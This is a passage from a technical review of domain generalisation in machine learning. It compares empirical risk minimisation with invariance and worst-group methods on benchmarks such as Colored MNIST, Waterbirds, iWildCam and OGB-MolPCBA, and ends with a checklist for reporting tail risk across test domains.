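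ERM training also does not necessarily contribute much to the features. On Office-Home, Li and colleagues' linear classifier on fixed DINO features scored 73.6, while ERM scored 66.5 in the published DomainBed results after fine-tuning a whole network. On PACS, the linear classifier scored 74.3 and ERM scored 85.5. The two used different networks, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that pretraining can supply most of what a classifier needs on some datasets. Sometimes the features themselves cause the failure. *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* lists "test set inseparability" as one failure mode, and no last layer can separate classes that the features do not distinguish.

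### What pretraining may already have covered

If useful features come from pretraining, an algorithm that starts from the same network as ERM also gets those features, so its objective has less to add. For very large pretrained models, the pretraining data may also include the supposedly "unseen" domains. Teterwak and colleagues found near-copies of DomainBed images among web images, which is one sign of this.

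Even without copies of the test images in its training data, a model that has seen millions of other sketches has learned about sketches. To test this effect, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) sorted a large collection of web images into natural photographs and renditions, such as drawings and paintings, and trained CLIP models on the photographs alone. These models did much worse on renditions than models trained on a mixture. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to new styles therefore comes from having seen those styles in training.

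A second paper led by Teterwak, *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024), divides the test images into two groups by how strongly the pretrained model already associates each image with the name of its class. Recent methods do very well on images with a strong association and poorly on those with a weak one. Average performance over both groups can therefore rise as pretraining improves, without any progress on images that pretraining did not cover. However, an image may have a weak association either because its style is new to the model or because it is blurred or wrongly labelled, and no method should be expected to do well on blurred or wrongly labelled images.

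Without fine-tuning, CLIP is far more accurate on PACS than on Terra Incognita, which fits the prior-exposure explanation. Prior exposure accounts less well for DomainBed's original result, since the ResNet-50 in that study was pretrained only on ImageNet, which consists largely of photographs. It cannot account for Napoli and Borin's finding that no other objective significantly beat ERM on smartphone motion data, because pretraining on images could not have covered those domains.

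## Shifts on which empirical risk minimisation fails

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) uses any feature that predicts the label in the training data, so it should fail in a new domain where such a feature is misleading. Researchers can build datasets where this happens, and on the best-known one ERM is less accurate than random guessing.

### Colored MNIST

In Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 90% of images in one training domain, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test domain. The digit's shape agrees with the label 75% of the time in every domain, because a random quarter of the digits were deliberately mislabelled.

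Over the two training domains together, colour is right 85% of the time. Given the label, colour and shape err independently, so the best classifier for the training data adds their log odds, which are $\ln(0.85/0.15)=1.73$ for colour and $\ln(0.75/0.25)=1.10$ for shape. Whenever the two disagree, colour wins. Now let $s$ be the share of disagreements in which a predictor follows shape instead. Its percentage accuracy is

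$$\text{training: }\;85-10s\qquad\qquad\text{test: }\;10+65s$$

Each point of training accuracy gained by trusting colour costs 6.5 points in the test domain.

Eastwood and colleagues tested ERM and six other methods on this dataset. Two of them are new here: inter-environmental gradient alignment, which penalises differences between the domains' gradients, and spectral decoupling, which penalises large outputs. Each method trained one set of networks from random weights and another from networks that had already had some ERM training:

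| Method | Test accuracy, random start | Test accuracy, ERM start |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.9 | 27.9 |
| Group DRO | 27.3 | 29.0 |
| Gradient alignment | 50.7 | 57.7 |
| IRM | 52.5 | 69.7 |
| Spectral decoupling | 49.4 | 70.3 |
| EQRM | 53.4 | 71.4 |
| V-REx | **55.2** | **71.6** |

ERM trained on grey digits, which carry no colour information, reaches 72.1% accuracy. V-REx and EQRM come within one percentage point of that when they are initialised with ERM.

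Group DRO fails because colour predicts the label better than shape does, even in the harder training domain. The two-camera example has the same error rates, and group DRO fails there for the same reason. IRM, V-REx and EQRM can avoid relying on colour because its reliability differs between the two training domains.

From a random start, however, the five methods other than ERM and Group DRO score between 49.4% and 55.2%, where guessing would score 50%. This is probably because a network that gives the same output for every image has equal risk in both domains, so a strong penalty can stop the network from learning anything. After some ERM training, the network already responds to both colour and shape, and the penalty only has to remove its reliance on colour. Eastwood and colleagues point out that earlier papers achieved the same effect by phasing in the penalty late in training. The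 high scores also depend on hyperparameters chosen with test-domain labels, as IRM's did in the comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz.

A recent experiment shows that this success is fragile. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) used the same colour probabilities with 5,000 images per training domain. ERM scored 27.2%, IRM scored lower, and the paper's own method scored highest at 45.2%, which is still worse than guessing. The paper attributes IRM's result to enforcing the wrong kind of invariance, since the label determines the colour in this dataset and not the reverse. This can hardly be the whole explanation, because IRM reached 69.7% with the same colour probabilities in Eastwood and colleagues' experiment. The smaller training sets or the training schedule may matter as much.

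More varied training domains would help ERM without any change to its objective. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) added a fourth domain to Colored MNIST. Accuracy in the worst domain stayed far below the median when colour predicted the label correctly 70% of the time in the added domain, but the gap nearly closed when it did so only 20% of the time. The averages across training domains explain this for ERM. With domains at 90%, 80% and 70%, colour is correct 80% of the time overall, more often than shape. Replacing the 70% domain with the 20% one lowers colour's average to 63%, below that of shape.

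### Known subgroups

In Waterbirds, 5% of the training images show a bird on the unusual background. Yet in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment, ERM reached a worst-group accuracy of only 63.7%, while Group DRO reached 91.4%.

CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, has a similar imbalance. The task is to recognise blond hair, and the groups are defined by hair colour and sex. About 24% of the women are blond but only 2% of the men, so just 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. A classifier can therefore label nearly all the images correctly while missing most blond men.

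Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, asked whether such datasets need a worst-case algorithm at all. They tried two simple ways to balance the groups: drawing images from each group equally often, and discarding images until every group is as small as the smallest. Each method got 50 random hyperparameter settings, with five runs of each. The table gives accuracy in the worst group:

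| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Equal sampling of groups | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | **72.0** | 78.4 |
| Discarding to equal size | 85.6 | **89.1** | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group DRO | **86.9** | 87.1 | **78.0** | 69.9 | **80.5** |

Group DRO's lead comes entirely from MultiNLI. Over the other three datasets, discarding averages 82.2 and Group DRO 81.3, and the difference on each dataset is within the variation between runs. On Waterbirds, discarding leaves 224 of the 4,795 images, in four groups of 56. Its worst-group accuracy is still higher than that of ERM trained on the full set. Discarding is also about seven times faster than Group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that collecting more data is not always the right advice for someone who cares about the worst group.

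ERM's score on Waterbirds is almost 22 points higher in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments than in Sagawa and colleagues'. Idrissi and colleagues chose every method's hyperparameters and stopping point by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels for those data. When they used average accuracy instead, ERM's mean score over the four datasets fell by 15.6 points and Group DRO's by 14.9. Both drops are about twice the 7-point gap between the two methods, so knowing which groups to check raised scores more than changing the training objective did. A developer who does not know what will change at the next hospital does not know which groups to check.

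### Why ERM uses a feature it does not need

On Colored MNIST, using colour lowers ERM's training error, because shape alone predicts the wrong label a quarter of the time. On Waterbirds, a bird's appearance determines its label, so a classifier doesn't need the background. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) therefore studies tasks that should be easy, in which one set of features determines the label perfectly and has the same distribution in every domain. The spurious feature takes only two values in training and is independent of the other features given the label. The paper identifies two mechanisms that still lead ERM to use the spurious feature.

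Nagarajan and colleagues call the first a *geometric skew*. It concerns the *max-margin classifier*, the linear classifier with the smallest weights that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Gradient descent on the usual classification losses approaches this classifier if a linear classifier can fit all the data and training continues long enough. On MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, they found that the max-margin classifier's weights grow with the size of the training set. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more hard examples.

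An invented version of Waterbirds shows the consequence. Suppose each waterbird has a positive shape score and a background score of 1 on water or −1 on land, and landbirds are the mirror image. Among the thousand or so waterbirds on water, the hardest has a shape score of 0.2. Among the 56 on land, the hardest has a score of 1, because so small a sample happens to contain no hard ones. With a weight $w$ on shape and $b$ on background, the classifier must satisfy

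$$0.2w+b\ge 1\qquad\text{and}\qquad w-b\ge 1$$

With shape alone, $w$ would have to be 5. Because the background helps with the hard bird, the smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are $w=\tfrac53$ and $b=\tfrac23$. If that bird is on land instead, its score falls from 1 to $-\tfrac13$ and the classifier gets it wrong.

Nagarajan and colleagues prove a general version. Let $r$ be the size of the weights needed to classify the minority group without the spurious feature, divided by the size needed to classify all the data that way. For a spurious feature with values of 1 and −1, the max-margin classifier gives it a weight $b$ with

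$$1-2\sqrt r\;\le\;b\;\le\;\frac1r-1$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.2, so these limits are 0.11 and 4, which is a wide range. They are more informative when $r$ is near 0 or 1. As the minority shrinks, $r$ approaches 0 and the lower limit approaches 1. If the minority is as hard to classify as the whole dataset, $r$ is 1 and the spurious feature gets no weight.

The example also explains why discarding data works. With only 56 waterbirds left on water, the hardest of them will probably also have a shape score near 1. The smallest weights are then $w=1$ and $b=0$, and the classifier gets the hard bird right on any background. Counting each waterbird on land 20 times changes neither inequality, so the max-margin classifier stays the same. Consistent with this, Idrissi and colleagues found in a simulated task that reweighting worked only if they stopped training early, and that the worst group's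 accuracy declined as training went on. *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (2022) proves that balancing groups by discarding data lowers the worst-group error of a margin-based classifier when the data have heavy tails, meaning that extreme examples are fairly common.

The other mechanism, a *statistical skew*, appears even when both groups are equally hard. Suppose every waterbird has a shape score of 1, every landbird has −1, and the background matches the bird with probability $p$. The max-margin classifier ignores the background, but gradient descent takes very long to reach it. For the exponential loss and continuous training from zero, the weights at time $t$ have an exact solution:

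$$w+b=\ln(1+2pt),\qquad w-b=\ln(1+2(1-p)t)$$

With $p=0.95$, the background's weight is 24% of the shape's weight at $t=1{,}000$ and still 11% at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. The first steps increase the weight of any feature that correlates with the label. The loss then becomes so small that later steps change the ratio very slowly. At $p=0.5$ the background never gets any weight, so sampling groups equally removes the statistical skew, but not the geometric skew.

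To isolate this effect in neural networks, Nagarajan and colleagues made two copies of a set of images, one where a spurious feature agreed with the label and one where it disagreed. They duplicated the agreeing copy until it was ten times as large. Duplicates add no new hard examples, so the geometry stayed the same. Networks trained on the unbalanced set still relied more on the spurious feature, on both handwritten digits and CIFAR-10.

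The proofs cover linear classifiers on these easy tasks and show that ERM does not fail there if both skews are absent. On real tasks, ERM can also fail for other reasons. In one of the paper's experiments, most photographs of cats and dogs had a blue tint and a few had a green one, with no visible link between tint and label. A network's accuracy still fell by at least 20 points when all the test images were green. Nagarajan and colleagues trace this to a subtler correlation between the label and a difference between colour channels. They leave open whether a single remedy can address every cause of failure, and they interpret ERM's strong benchmark results as a sign that better methods may not have been found yet, rather than as a defence of ERM.

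### Why common benchmarks seldom show the failure

Relying on a spurious feature lowers accuracy only in some new domains. If colour were right 80% of the time in the test domain of Colored MNIST, a predictor that followed colour would score 80% and one that followed shape would score 75%, so ERM would do better by using the feature that researchers want it to ignore. Following colour is less accurate than following shape only when colour is right less than 75% of the time. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a 2024 workshop paper, gives a general condition for such failures: the non-causal correlation must reverse, or weaken enough, in the test domain.

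Many benchmarks do not test the shifts on which empirical risk minimisation fails. *OoD-Bench* distinguishes *diversity shift*, where new domains contain things absent from the old ones, such as sketches after photographs, from *correlation shift*, where the relation between a feature and the label changes. Most earlier work used datasets dominated by diversity shift, and Colored MNIST drew attention to correlation shift. According to Dong and colleagues, measurements made for NICO++, a benchmark of 200,000 images, also showed that earlier datasets covered only a narrow range of shifts.

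One symptom is *accuracy on the line*, which Miller and colleagues (2021) described in *Accuracy on the Line*. They compared many models and found that accuracy in new domains rose with accuracy on new data from the training domains, including on two WILDS datasets, iWildCam and FMoW. In the formal definition, every model $f$ in the comparison satisfies

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{train}}(f))-a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}}(f))\big|\le\epsilon$$

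where $\mathrm{acc}_{\text{train}}$ is accuracy on unseen data from the training domains, $a$ is a constant and $\epsilon$ is small. $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the normal distribution function, stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. When $a$ is positive, a better score at home goes with a better score elsewhere, so someone who wants accuracy in a new domain can simply improve ordinary accuracy, as ERM does. On Colored MNIST the two formulas above give the opposite pattern for models that differ only in how much they trust colour.

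Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that benchmarks with accuracy on the line are misspecified for measuring robustness to spurious correlations. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose reliance on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still have it. Those datasets came from DomainBed and WILDS, according to Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025).

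The same article gives a medical example of this kind of shift. A model learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays of patients, many of whom already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. The tube is an effect of the label, like the blood marker in the toxin example, and is missing in the undiagnosed patients for whom the model would be most useful. Salaudeen and colleagues suggest finding more such shifts by looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic.

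Other papers also find that accuracy on the line does not always hold. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022), Teney and colleagues attribute the inverse relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy to spurious features, and expect it to be more likely under larger shifts. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) gives three conditions that together break the positive relation for linear classifiers: the classifier gives weight to irrelevant features, the shift moves those features against their weights, and many examples lie close to the decision boundary. Noisy labels can lead a classifier to give weight to irrelevant features. *Understanding Domain Generalization* shows that several specialised algorithms can learn invariant features despite noisy labels, but its experiments with added label noise found no clear evidence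 that this makes them better in general.

An average over a test domain can also hide the inverse pattern. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. Their method, OODSelect, searches for a subset of a given size on which accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with accuracy in the training domains. The table gives the largest subsets with a correlation of about −0.3:

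| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |
| Terra Incognita (one location) | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| VLCS (one collection) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Chest X-rays (one source) | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |

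On the chest X-rays, the correlation is 0.86 over all images and −0.60 on the subset. Patients with certain conditions of the lung lining are more common in the subset than in the full set, so a model that looks better overall may be worse for them.

A search for negative correlations will find some by chance, but Salaudeen and colleagues measured these on models not used in the search. The pattern also held when the two sets of models had different kinds of architecture. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the selected subsets are not simply the hardest images. These checks are good evidence that the pattern is real, but weaker evidence that spurious features cause it. If the new hospital labels some conditions differently from the training hospitals, a model that has learned the training labels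 well will disagree with the new labels more often. Better models would then score lower on those images without using any spurious feature.

Salaudeen and colleagues also discuss the opposite view, that a correlation is not spurious if it still helps prediction over a whole new domain. They reply that a correlation such as the one between gender and occupation may persist in most data and still harm the people who do not fit it. The disagreement is partly about objectives. For an ecologist who wants the lowest mean error over cameras drawn at random, a benchmark with accuracy on the line measures the right thing, and a good score on it is evidence for ERM. The same score is of little use to someone worried about patients without chest tubes. But a benchmark chosen because higher accuracy in the training domains goes with lower accuracy elsewhere puts ERM at a disadvantage from the start,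 so ERM's failure on it does not show how often such shifts occur in practice.

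## How to report results over many test domains

In *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned with ERM averaged 85.3% accuracy on PACS. It scored 97.4% on photographs, 86.1% on art, 80.4% on cartoons and 77.1% on sketches, so its error rate on sketches was almost nine times its error rate on photographs. Someone who wants to classify sketches learns little from the average. When the researchers trained only the last layer of the same pretrained network, average accuracy was 67.3%. Accuracy was 31 points lower on sketches but slightly higher on photographs.

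A paper with four test domains can print every result, but one with hundreds needs a summary. The mean is the right summary only for readers with an average-case objective.

### Quantiles and the whole distribution

Eastwood and colleagues propose a fuller protocol. For each method they report the mean, lowest and highest risks over the test domains, and the quantiles at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 and 0.99. They also plot the smoothed distribution of risks. A cumulative plot shows what share of domains stays below a given risk and, read the other way, what risk a given share of domains stays below. The protocol does not depend on how the predictor was trained, so it suits ERM as well as EQRM. For Colored MNIST, where the experimenter controls the shift, they plot accuracy over a series of test domains that differ more and more from the training domains.

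The official score for the Amazon dataset in WILDS is the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers. ERM scores 53.8% in Sener and Koltun's comparison, so its accuracy is 53.8% or lower for about one in ten new reviewers. A single quantile makes methods easy to rank, but it doesn't show how accurate a method is for most reviewers or how low its accuracy falls for the worst-served ones.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz called their study a search for "lost" domain generalisation. Eastwood and colleagues conclude from their own results that the performance was probably never lost, only "invisible through the lens of average performance".

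The iWildCam results show that mean risk can leave out important differences between methods. IRM has a higher mean risk than ERM (1.53 against 1.31) and a higher maximum (7.46 against 5.25), but a lower 0.9-quantile (2.36 against 2.73). A user who can accept failure at one camera in ten might therefore prefer IRM, while a user who cares about the mean or the maximum would prefer ERM.

The protocol is a good one, but there is little evidence that averages have hidden progress. If they had, the algorithms that tied with ERM on average should clearly beat it in the tail. On iWildCam, CORAL's tail is only slightly better than ERM's, and Group DRO's is worse. EQRM's tail is much better at high quantile levels, but its mean risk is also lower, so a table of averages would have shown its advantage. On DomainBed, the benchmark that prompted the claim, Eastwood and colleagues concede that four or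 six domains are too few to compare tails meaningfully.

### How many test domains a tail claim needs

Suppose a developer fixes a predictor and then tests it on $N$ domains drawn independently from the meta-distribution. The chance that one domain's risk falls below the $\alpha$-quantile is at most $\alpha$, so the chance that all $N$ risks do is at most $\alpha^N$. In every other case, the largest observed risk is at least as high as the quantile. It is therefore an upper limit on the $\alpha$-quantile with 95% confidence if

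$$\alpha^N\le 0.05,\qquad\text{or}\qquad N\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln\alpha}$$

| Test domains | Highest quantile level that the largest risk bounds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.47 |
| 29 | 0.90 |
| 48 (iWildCam) | 0.94 |
| 59 | 0.95 |
| 299 | 0.99 |

Four test domains are too few to support a claim about the median. A single run of DomainBed has one test domain, so its risk bounds only the 0.05-quantile, which is too low to be useful.

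The largest risk is a crude upper limit because a single unusual domain can determine it. With at least 46 test domains, the developer can instead use the second-largest risk, which bounds the 0.9-quantile with 95% confidence. iWildCam's 48 cameras are just enough, but the resulting limits are loose. The published 0.99-quantiles lie a little below the maxima. If they come from linear interpolation between the two worst cameras, the second-worst camera has a risk of about 4.7 under ERM and 3.7 under the version of EQRM trained at 0.9. The estimated 0.9-quantiles are only 2.73 and 1.81, so the true 0.9-quantile could be far above the estimate for both methods. The 0.99-quantiles contain almost no information beyond the risks of the two worst cameras, and bounding them with the same confidence would require at least 299 test domains.

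Comparing many methods requires still more test domains. The iWildCam table has nine rows, and the limit for each row could be misleading. For all nine limits to hold with 95% confidence, it is enough that $\alpha^N\le 0.05/9$. At a level of 0.9, this takes 50 domains instead of the 29 needed for a single limit.

All of these figures depend on the domains being a random sample. If a researcher picks test hospitals because they are nearby or willing, adding more of them does not make the limit valid for other hospitals. But a worst-case claim about a complete list of domains does not require sampling domains. If the user cares only about the five world regions in FMoW, the worst of them is the true worst case, apart from sampling error within each region.

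### OGB-MolPCBA and the problem of tiny domains

The molecular dataset OGB-MolPCBA has 43,793 test domains, more than enough to estimate a 0.99-quantile. Eastwood and colleagues report these risks:

| Method | Mean | Median | 0.9-quantile | 0.99-quantile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | **0.051** | 0.017 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 16.04 |
| EQRM, 0.25 | 0.054 | 0.016 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 15.46 |
| EQRM, 0.5 | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 11.33 |
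| EQRM, 0.75 | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.13 | 0.47 | 12.15 |
| EQRM, 0.9 | 0.052 | 0.015 | 0.12 | 0.47 | 10.81 |
| EQRM, 0.99 | 0.053 | **0.014** | **0.11** | **0.46** | **7.16** |

The published table also has rows for IRM, Group DRO and CORAL, but these cannot be right. The quantiles for IRM and Group DRO are identical to those in the iWildCam table. The means for IRM and CORAL are also too low. When a loss is never negative, its mean must be at least half its median, because at least half the domains have a risk at or above the median. This is quick to check in any published table. IRM's median is listed as 1.24, so its mean must be at least 0.62, but the table gives 0.073. CORAL's median is listed as 0.32 and its mean as 0.055, which is also impossible. The conference version by Eastwood and colleagues has the same rows, and so does *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, the thesis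 of one of the researchers.

Among the remaining rows, ERM has the lowest mean and EQRM trained at 0.99 has the lowest value in every other column. Most of the differences are small, but the maximum falls from 16.04 to 7.16, a drop that Eastwood and colleagues highlight. This drop would barely change a mean, because one domain with a risk of 16.04 adds less than 0.0004 to an average over 43,793 domains.

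The problem is that the maximum risk over such small domains may depend on only a few molecules. Eastwood and colleagues give an average domain size of 3.6 examples. This matches the dataset as a whole, which has 437,929 molecules in 120,084 domains according to Koh and colleagues. The test domains may be smaller. There are 43,793 of them, which is a tenth of the number of molecules, rounded to the nearest whole number, and test sets commonly contain a tenth of the data. If this one does, every test domain consists of one molecule. The risk distribution over domains is then the distribution of the loss over molecules, and the maximum is the loss on the worst molecule.

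With only a few test examples per domain, chance alone produces a tail of high measured errors. Suppose a predictor's true error is exactly 10% in every domain and each domain has four test examples. The measured error will be 0% in about 66% of domains, 25% in 29%, and 50% or more in 5%. The measured 0.9-quantile is therefore 25% and the 0.99-quantile is 50%, although both true quantiles are 10%. With 100 examples per domain, the measured 0.9-quantile would be 14%, and with 1,000 about 11%.

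Two checks help to separate hard domains from those whose measured error is high by chance. The first is to subtract the average sampling variance from the variance of the measured risks, which gives an estimate of the variance of the true risks. In the four-example case, sampling alone gives a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, which accounts for the entire spread. The second is to split each domain's examples in half and see whether the domains with high error in one half also have high error in the other. Neither check is possible when a domain has only one example. A researcher can instead merge small domains or leave them out, but has to report this because it changes the population that the quantile describes.

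As on iWildCam, a lower loss may also reflect less confidence rather than more correct answers. If the loss is cross-entropy, a loss of 16.04 on a single prediction means the model gave the right answer a probability of about one in nine million, and a loss of 7.16 means about one in 1,300, so both predictions are wrong. Tables of risk quantiles should therefore include quantiles of the error rate.

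### Comparing methods domain by domain

Comparing two methods hospital by hospital gives a more precise estimate of their difference, because a hospital with blurry slides is hard for every method. Suppose each method's errors vary across 20 test hospitals with a standard deviation of 12 points, and the two methods' errors have a correlation of 0.95. If we treat the two averages as unrelated, the standard error of their difference is 3.8 points. If we instead subtract one method's error from the other's at each hospital and average the differences, it is 0.85 points. A gain of two points would be indistinguishable from noise in the first analysis but fairly convincing in the second. The second analysis requires both methods' errors at every hospital, which a table of averages does not supply.

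Differences by domain also show whether two predictors fail at different hospitals. Quantiles cannot show this, because the two predictors can have identical risk distributions even when they fail in different places. A hospital that already uses one of them successfully would want to know this before switching to the other.

The standard error of a difference between two quantiles has no simple formula, but resampling works reasonably well. The researcher draws $N$ domains with replacement from the $N$ test domains, keeping both methods' risks for each domain together, recalculates the difference, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of these differences is an approximate 95% confidence interval. Resampling gives unreliable intervals for the maximum and for quantiles close to it, because it never produces a domain harder than the hardest observed one.

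In their smartphone study, Napoli and Borin use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, a paired test that ranks the differences by size and checks whether the gains or the losses have the larger ranks. With one pair for each of their six datasets, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.031, which a method can reach only by winning on all six. With one pair for each of the four phone positions on the body, the smallest is 0.125. Yet they report a significant gain on new phone positions for a single network, so they must have used more than one pair per position, presumably one for each random seed. Testing three networks on the same position does not show how the gain varies between positions, so their result is good evidence of a gain on those four positions but weaker evidence of a gain on a fifth.

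### Seeds, model selection and domains that take turns

Retraining a method with new random seeds shows how much its results depend on randomness in training, but it adds no test domains. Three runs on iWildCam produce 144 camera risks, but a claim about the tail still has data from only 48 cameras. Error bars computed from seeds alone, as in many DomainBed tables, leave out the larger uncertainty from which domains were in the test set.

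It is also better to compute the quantile separately for each run and report every value than to average the runs first. Suppose a hospital's error is 6%, 6% and 60% in three runs. Averaging them gives 24%, and the failure almost disappears from the tail. But a developer deploys only one of the three networks, and has a one-in-three chance of deploying the one that fails at that hospital.

Model selection should use the same statistic as the paper's claim. Napoli and Borin choose checkpoints and hyperparameters by mean accuracy on validation data from the training domains, which suits the averages they report. A paper that claims a low 0.9-quantile of risk should choose by the 0.9-quantile across validation domains, and it needs enough domains to estimate that quantile. By the rule above, the largest risk over iWildCam's 32 validation cameras is an upper bound on about the 0.91-quantile.

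A reader who can do little tuning also wants to know how a method performs at ordinary hyperparameter settings, not just the best one, so Napoli and Borin report the percentage of all runs, at every setting they tried, in which a method beats ERM. Over both kinds of shift, the figure was 52.9% for ERM++, 40.6% for CORAL, 39.9% for Group DRO and 33.6% for V-REx.

Another problem with small benchmarks is that their results are not independent, because the domains take turns as the test set. With the four styles of PACS, any two training sets share two of their three domains, and each test domain is in the training data for the other three runs. If the errors of the four results had a correlation of 0.3, their mean would be only as precise as the mean of 2.1 independent results. The correlation could also be negative. If sketches are both hard to classify and useful to train on, the run that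 holds them out does badly and the other three do well.

The four results also come from four different networks, so the highest error is not the worst-case risk of any one network, and the quantiles do not describe any one network's risk distribution. The cleanest solution is to hold out many domains together and test a single trained network on all of them, as WILDS does with the iWildCam cameras.

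### Leakage from the test domains

A reported result describes new domains only if information about the test domains did not shape the predictor. A single final test cannot shape a predictor that is already finished. Over several years, however, researchers see results on the same test domains many times and keep the ideas that did well, so information about those domains shapes later predictors. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the benchmarking of domain generalisation contradictory, because measuring performance in a new domain already uses data from it. This is too strong for a single final test, but it is fair for benchmarks that are reused for years.

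*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* measures one source of such leakage. The table shows how many points of accuracy test-domain validation adds over training-domain validation when the same hyperparameters must be used for one, two or three test domains. In NICO++, the domains are the settings where the photographs were taken.

| Test domains | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
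| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |

Settings that happen to suit one domain are less likely to suit three, so the advantage shrinks. Even the largest values look small, but they matter because most algorithms in DomainBed differ from ERM by only about a point. The paper recommends testing each trained network on several domains. This is a good reason to use large test sets even if a user isn't interested in the tail.

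Pretraining is a second route. The same paper finds that on Office-Home, training only the last layer of a network pretrained on ImageNet gives 67.9% accuracy, while fine-tuning the whole network gives 65.5%. The researchers infer that much of the test accuracy comes from ImageNet and not from the training domains. The advantage of training only the last layer was usually greater for domains that resemble ImageNet. It disappeared with networks pretrained without labels. With one such network, training only the last layer gave 43.4% and fine-tuning the whole network gave 57.3%. The researchers therefore recommend comparing algorithms that start from such networks or from random weights.

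Their evidence is suggestive, but it has other explanations. Fine-tuning can damage good features, as the paper notes, and training only the last layer would then do better even without any special overlap between ImageNet and the test domain. Features learned without labels may also be harder for a single layer to use.

Some rankings changed a great deal when ten algorithms were rerun under the new rules. RSC, which suppresses the most predictive features during training, rose from seventh place to second. Fishr, which matches the variance of gradients across domains, fell from third to eighth with one kind of network and to sixth with another, a vision transformer. ERM stayed in the middle, at fifth or sixth. But ranks exaggerate small differences. With the vision transformer, the algorithms from second to seventh place were within 0.4 points of one another. The only stable result was that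 SWAD, which keeps ERM's loss, came first, by 1.1 to 2.0 points. A paper should therefore report differences in accuracy with their uncertainty, not ranks.

### A checklist, applied to an invented study

A developer has trained a tumour detector with ERM and with a new method. She tests both on 30 hospitals drawn at random from a national register, none of them in the training data, with 500 slides from each. These are the percentage errors:

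| Number of hospitals | ERM | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 6 | 8 |
| 6 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 14 |
| 2 | 30 | 18 |
| 1 | 40 | 44 |

Her report should do the following:

- *Describe the test domains.* It should give the population, the way she sampled it, the number of domains and the number of examples in each. With 500 slides, an error of 20% has a standard error of 1.8 points, so most of the spread between hospitals is real.
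- *Name the objective in advance.* She should choose the quantile level before seeing any test results, and select hyperparameters by the same measure. Suppose she chose 0.9.
- *Give several summaries and the raw results.* The mean error is 10.9% for both methods. The median is 6% for ERM and 8% for the new method, the 0.9-quantile is 20% and 14%, and the maximum is 40% and 44%. She should state how she computed the quantiles and publish the error at every hospital.
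- *Put a limit on the tail.* Thirty hospitals are just enough for the largest error to bound the 0.9-quantile with 95% confidence. The limit is 40% for ERM and 44% for the new method, taken one at a time. She cannot bound the 0.95-quantile in this way.
- *Compare the methods at each hospital.* ERM is better at 19 hospitals, the new method at five, and they tie at six. The difference in mean error is 0.07 points with a standard error of 0.75. Resampling the hospitals gives a 95% interval of 0 to 12 points for the reduction in the 0.9-quantile.
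- *Report training runs separately.* Suppose two further runs give 0.9-quantiles of 18% and 22% for ERM, and 15% and 21% for the new method. The new method's worst run is then no better than a typical run of ERM.
- *Disclose all contact with the test domains.* This includes the pretraining data, the selection rule and the number of earlier versions she tried on the same hospitals. If she tried a dozen and kept the best, 14% is probably too low.
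- *Add the error on new slides from the training hospitals.* The guidelines for developers by Koh and colleagues also ask for performance on both familiar and new domains. Without it, a reader cannot tell a method that generalises better from one that is simply more accurate everywhere.

She can claim that the two methods have about the same mean error and that ERM is better at most hospitals. The new method probably has the lower 0.9-quantile of error, but 30 hospitals and three runs are too few to be sure. She has no grounds for calling it safer in the worst case, because it had the highest error in her study, 44%.
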